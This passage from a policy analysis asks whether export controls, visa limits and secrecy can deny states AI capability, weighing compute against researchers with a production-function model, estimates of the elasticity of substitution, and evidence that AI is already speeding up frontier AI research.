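Evasion has weakened the chip controls considerably. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Renting compute abroad has probably mattered more. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian trade publication citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote use of foreign data centres that year at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips. That is roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output of about 1.5 million chips, which is equivalent to between 0.75 million and 1.1 million H100s, depending on which of its chips are counted.

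ServerNews also gave a forecast of 2.8 million H100-equivalents of rented compute by the end of 2027, but the US rule of November 2026 on such data centres has probably made it too high. It will take time to find out how much Chinese developers have lost.

Outsiders can see large data centres but not exactly what is in them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye counted cooling units on satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power supply, then used chip sales to estimate its compute. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres and has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

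### Model weights and published ideas

A government cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, though it can keep a secret model from another state as long as nobody steals it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model performs about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues describe tests in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. The Chinese company Zhipu develops GLM, so the US government could not have kept it from Iran by regulating American companies.

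Published algorithms are the hardest input to deny. Anyone can read a paper on the day it appears, and a state that has the paper never needs to obtain it again. A country trying to block access would have to stop its researchers from publishing, which would also slow their own work, and Chinese researchers would still publish.

Unpublished ideas are much easier to keep from others. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies lose little by withholding such information.

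As frontier companies publish less, their rivals have more reason to hire their staff, and researchers become a larger part of the problem for a state trying to deny others AI technology.

### The case for people

DeepSeek is the main example for those who think skilled people can overcome technology denial. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, Zegart and Johnston conclude that controls on AI hardware may slow China's progress but will not stop it, because China has so many good researchers. They also think visa restrictions could backfire by speeding up China's own training of researchers while reducing American influence. In a later study, they argue that the United States can't close its talent gap with China through visa limits or export controls alone, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*.

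Many DeepSeek authors had spent their whole careers in China, so the United States had no visa or job to refuse them. The company's authors have also gained standing while chip controls were in place. Their median citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, according to the Hoover Institution, partly because other researchers were using the company's 2025 work.

DeepSeek had thousands of Nvidia chips to train on, so its success doesn't show that its researchers could have built the same models with a tenth as much compute.

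Slowing China may also be all the controls need to do. Adding a year to the time a state needs to build a frontier model is a success for the country imposing them, even if the state eventually builds one. Zegart and Johnston's conclusion is therefore compatible with the view that chip controls work well.

### Compute shortages in China

Chinese developers have identified chips as a major constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it.

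In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, made a similar complaint at a conference in Beijing. He said that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research on its next models, while his team needed most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. Companies that want investors and customers have little reason to exaggerate how far behind they are, though a developer may blame chips for other failings.

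The contrast between people and compute is striking. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China employs 41% of the leading researchers in the Carnegie study and the United States 34%. Dividing each country's share of compute by its share of researchers gives:

- United States: 72 ÷ 34 ≈ 2.1
- China: 10 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.24

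By this measure, the United States has about nine times as much compute per leading researcher. The difference in what researchers can use is probably smaller, because Chinese developers rent chips abroad and American data centres serve customers around the world.

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh similarly describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. He attributes this to steps that Washington and American AI companies took in a single month to cut off China's access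 to smuggled and rented chips and its use of American models' outputs for training.

A 3% gap can be as large as the step from one record to the next. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, which is 3% lower. China Daily's figure may come from a different measure, but it could easily be consistent with a gap of several months.

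A lag of six to nine months is still small for a country with a seventh of America's compute. Skilled researchers probably explain much of why the lag is so small, but so do published methods and training on the outputs of American models. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower already knows what is possible. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of their constraints, so the gap between the best models does not fully measure what Chinese researchers achieve.

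### How researchers and compute depend on each other

A *production function*, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs produces, can represent how researchers and compute depend on each other. If the two inputs are equally important, a common version is:

research output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × researchers^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that wants the same output at the lowest cost will increase its compute per researcher by σ%. The inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

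Suppose a state starts with 100 units of compute and 100 researchers, which give it an output of 100. A chip ban then cuts its compute to 10. If σ is 2, so that the inputs are substitutes, r is ½ and the state keeps 43% of its output:

(½ × √10 + ½ × √100)² ≈ 43

If σ is ½, so that they are complements, r is −1 and the state keeps only 18%:

1 ÷ (½ ÷ 10 + ½ ÷ 100) ≈ 18

The difference is much larger if the state tries to recover by recruiting.

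| Compute | Researchers | Output if substitutes (σ = 2) | Output if complements (σ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 43 | 18 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 302 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 43 | 18 |

If compute and researchers are substitutes, the state can return to its original output with about 284 researchers. If they are complements, even a million researchers could not raise its output above 20, because most of them would have no chips to work with. A talent program can therefore offset a chip ban fully or hardly at all, depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

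### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on headcount, wages, compute and the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They analysed in two ways how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to compute prices, and got opposite answers.

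Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could replace people.

The second estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. For this estimate, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but an experiment needs 100 times as much of it, the experiment costs ten times as much.

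The two versions differ because they rest on different assumptions about which experiments matter. If a test on a small model reliably predicts what will work in a large one, researchers can make good progress with small experiments. If many ideas work only at a certain size, the state has to pay for large experiments. Each assumption holds for some ideas, and experienced researchers are better at telling which ideas need a large experiment.

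The data for both versions are weak, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and headcounts that include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate, which they warn could be badly wrong, depends entirely on how headcount changed.

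Most of their checks gave similar results, including one limited to DeepMind, for which they had the best wage data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, just below 1, so even the baseline is not firm evidence that researchers can replace compute.

The companies in the study also had plenty of compute by the standards of an excluded state. OpenAI researchers who lost a tenth of their chips could probably cut only their least useful experiments. A team that lost nine-tenths would have to give up important ones, so substitution is likely to become harder as the shortage grows.

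Even excellent research doesn't remove the need for compute to train the final model. In a simple account of AI progress, a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A state with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need algorithms ten times as efficient to match the leader's models. If the state's labs publish those algorithms, as DeepSeek often does, the leader can use them too and restore the gap.

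### When AI does the research

Recruiting people matters less if chips can do their work. Whitfill and Wu describe research labour after the invention of an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. In simplified form:

research labour = human researchers + (chips running AI researchers ÷ chips per AI researcher)

If AI systems can do research, denying a state chips also denies it researchers. Suppose two states have 1,000 human researchers each, and an AI system that does the work of one researcher needs 10 chips. The leading state uses 100,000 chips this way, which gives it the equivalent of 11,000 researchers. The excluded state can spare 5,000 chips, which gives it the equivalent of 1,500. It would have to recruit 9,500 more people to match the leading state's research labour.

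An excluded state can recover some of that labour with open-weight models. Suppose the leading state refuses to share its best model, and the excluded state uses an open-weight one that needs 20 chips to do one researcher's work. Its 5,000 chips can then do the work of 250 researchers, but it would get none of this labour without chips to run the model.

Human researchers would still be important if AI could do only part of the job. If AI could instantly do eight days' work in a ten-day project, the project would still take two days, so research could speed up by at most a factor of five, however many chips a company had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies human labour as one of several possible bottlenecks for this reason, along with compute for experiments, training and running the AI. A researcher who could do the remaining two days' work would be more valuable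 than before.

Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July. People therefore still directed most of the work, but AI's share is already too large for a state planning a talent program to ignore.

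METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR had much less evidence about messy, real-world tasks.

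If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally, and only labour has grown, labour must have increased by the square of that:

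2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed by now may be around tenfold. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated more cautiously, from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce, that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

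Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR overstates AI's contribution to that acceleration. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute would also speed up progress. Using a model in which labour matters slightly more than compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In that model, doubling the pace requires about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles.

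Tadepalli's explanation is plausible because Anthropic has bought compute very quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that this spending has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's explanation concerns compute for experiments. If he is right, chips are even more important to deny, because an excluded state that obtained an excellent AI researcher would still lack the compute for experiments.

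Some forecasts suggest that the change will come soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Extrapolations from a few months of data can be badly wrong, and this one is hard to check because Anthropic removed so much evidence. But a doctoral student who starts in 2026 will probably graduate in 2030 or later, so a government training researchers as a hedge should take seriously the possibility that AI will do much of their work by then.

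A talent program could still be useful if AI systems did the research. People would have to decide what the systems should work on, check their results and keep the data centres running. A state that loses access to foreign models would also need people who understand its own. These jobs may require hundreds of good people rather than tens of thousands.

### How the answer differs by state

A large country that trains its own researchers can keep most of them even if other governments cooperate perfectly against it. Denying China researchers is much harder than denying it chips, though not as hard as denying it published algorithms. It is more useful to ask how much compute China's researchers will have. Automating research could make the country's large research community less of an advantage, because the United States has seven times as much compute for running automated researchers. Huawei's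 chips and China's open-weight models would help, but probably not enough to make up the difference before 2030.

People may be the easiest input to take away from a small state that depends on foreign staff. The UAE has plenty of compute but few researchers, much like the case in the last row of the table on research output. Researchers can leave because of a war or a better job offer from California, even if no law bars them from working there.

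Automation could help the UAE more than any other state discussed here. If AI running on its chips could do the work of thousands of researchers, it would matter much less that few leading researchers grew up there. But the UAE would then depend even more on compute, which is easier to cut off than a supply of researchers. It needs American approval to buy the chips, and it would probably depend on American models as well.

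A sanctioned state that is losing its graduates is worst off, because it is short of both compute and researchers. Suppose Iran has 1% of a leading country's compute and 10% of its researchers. By the same formula, Iran's research output would be about 4% of the leader's if compute and researchers are substitutes and 2% if they are complements. Doubling the number of researchers would raise this to about 7% in the first case but barely change it in the second. These figures are invented, and there is little public information about how many AI researchers Iran or North Korea has.

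Such a state can still rely on published papers and open-weight models, which it keeps even if its enemies tighten restrictions or its researchers emigrate. It would probably gain more by having its remaining researchers adapt those models than by having them train a frontier model from scratch. Adapting them would take far less compute and still produce useful AI for specific purposes, including military ones, but it would be a much weaker hedge than training a frontier model.
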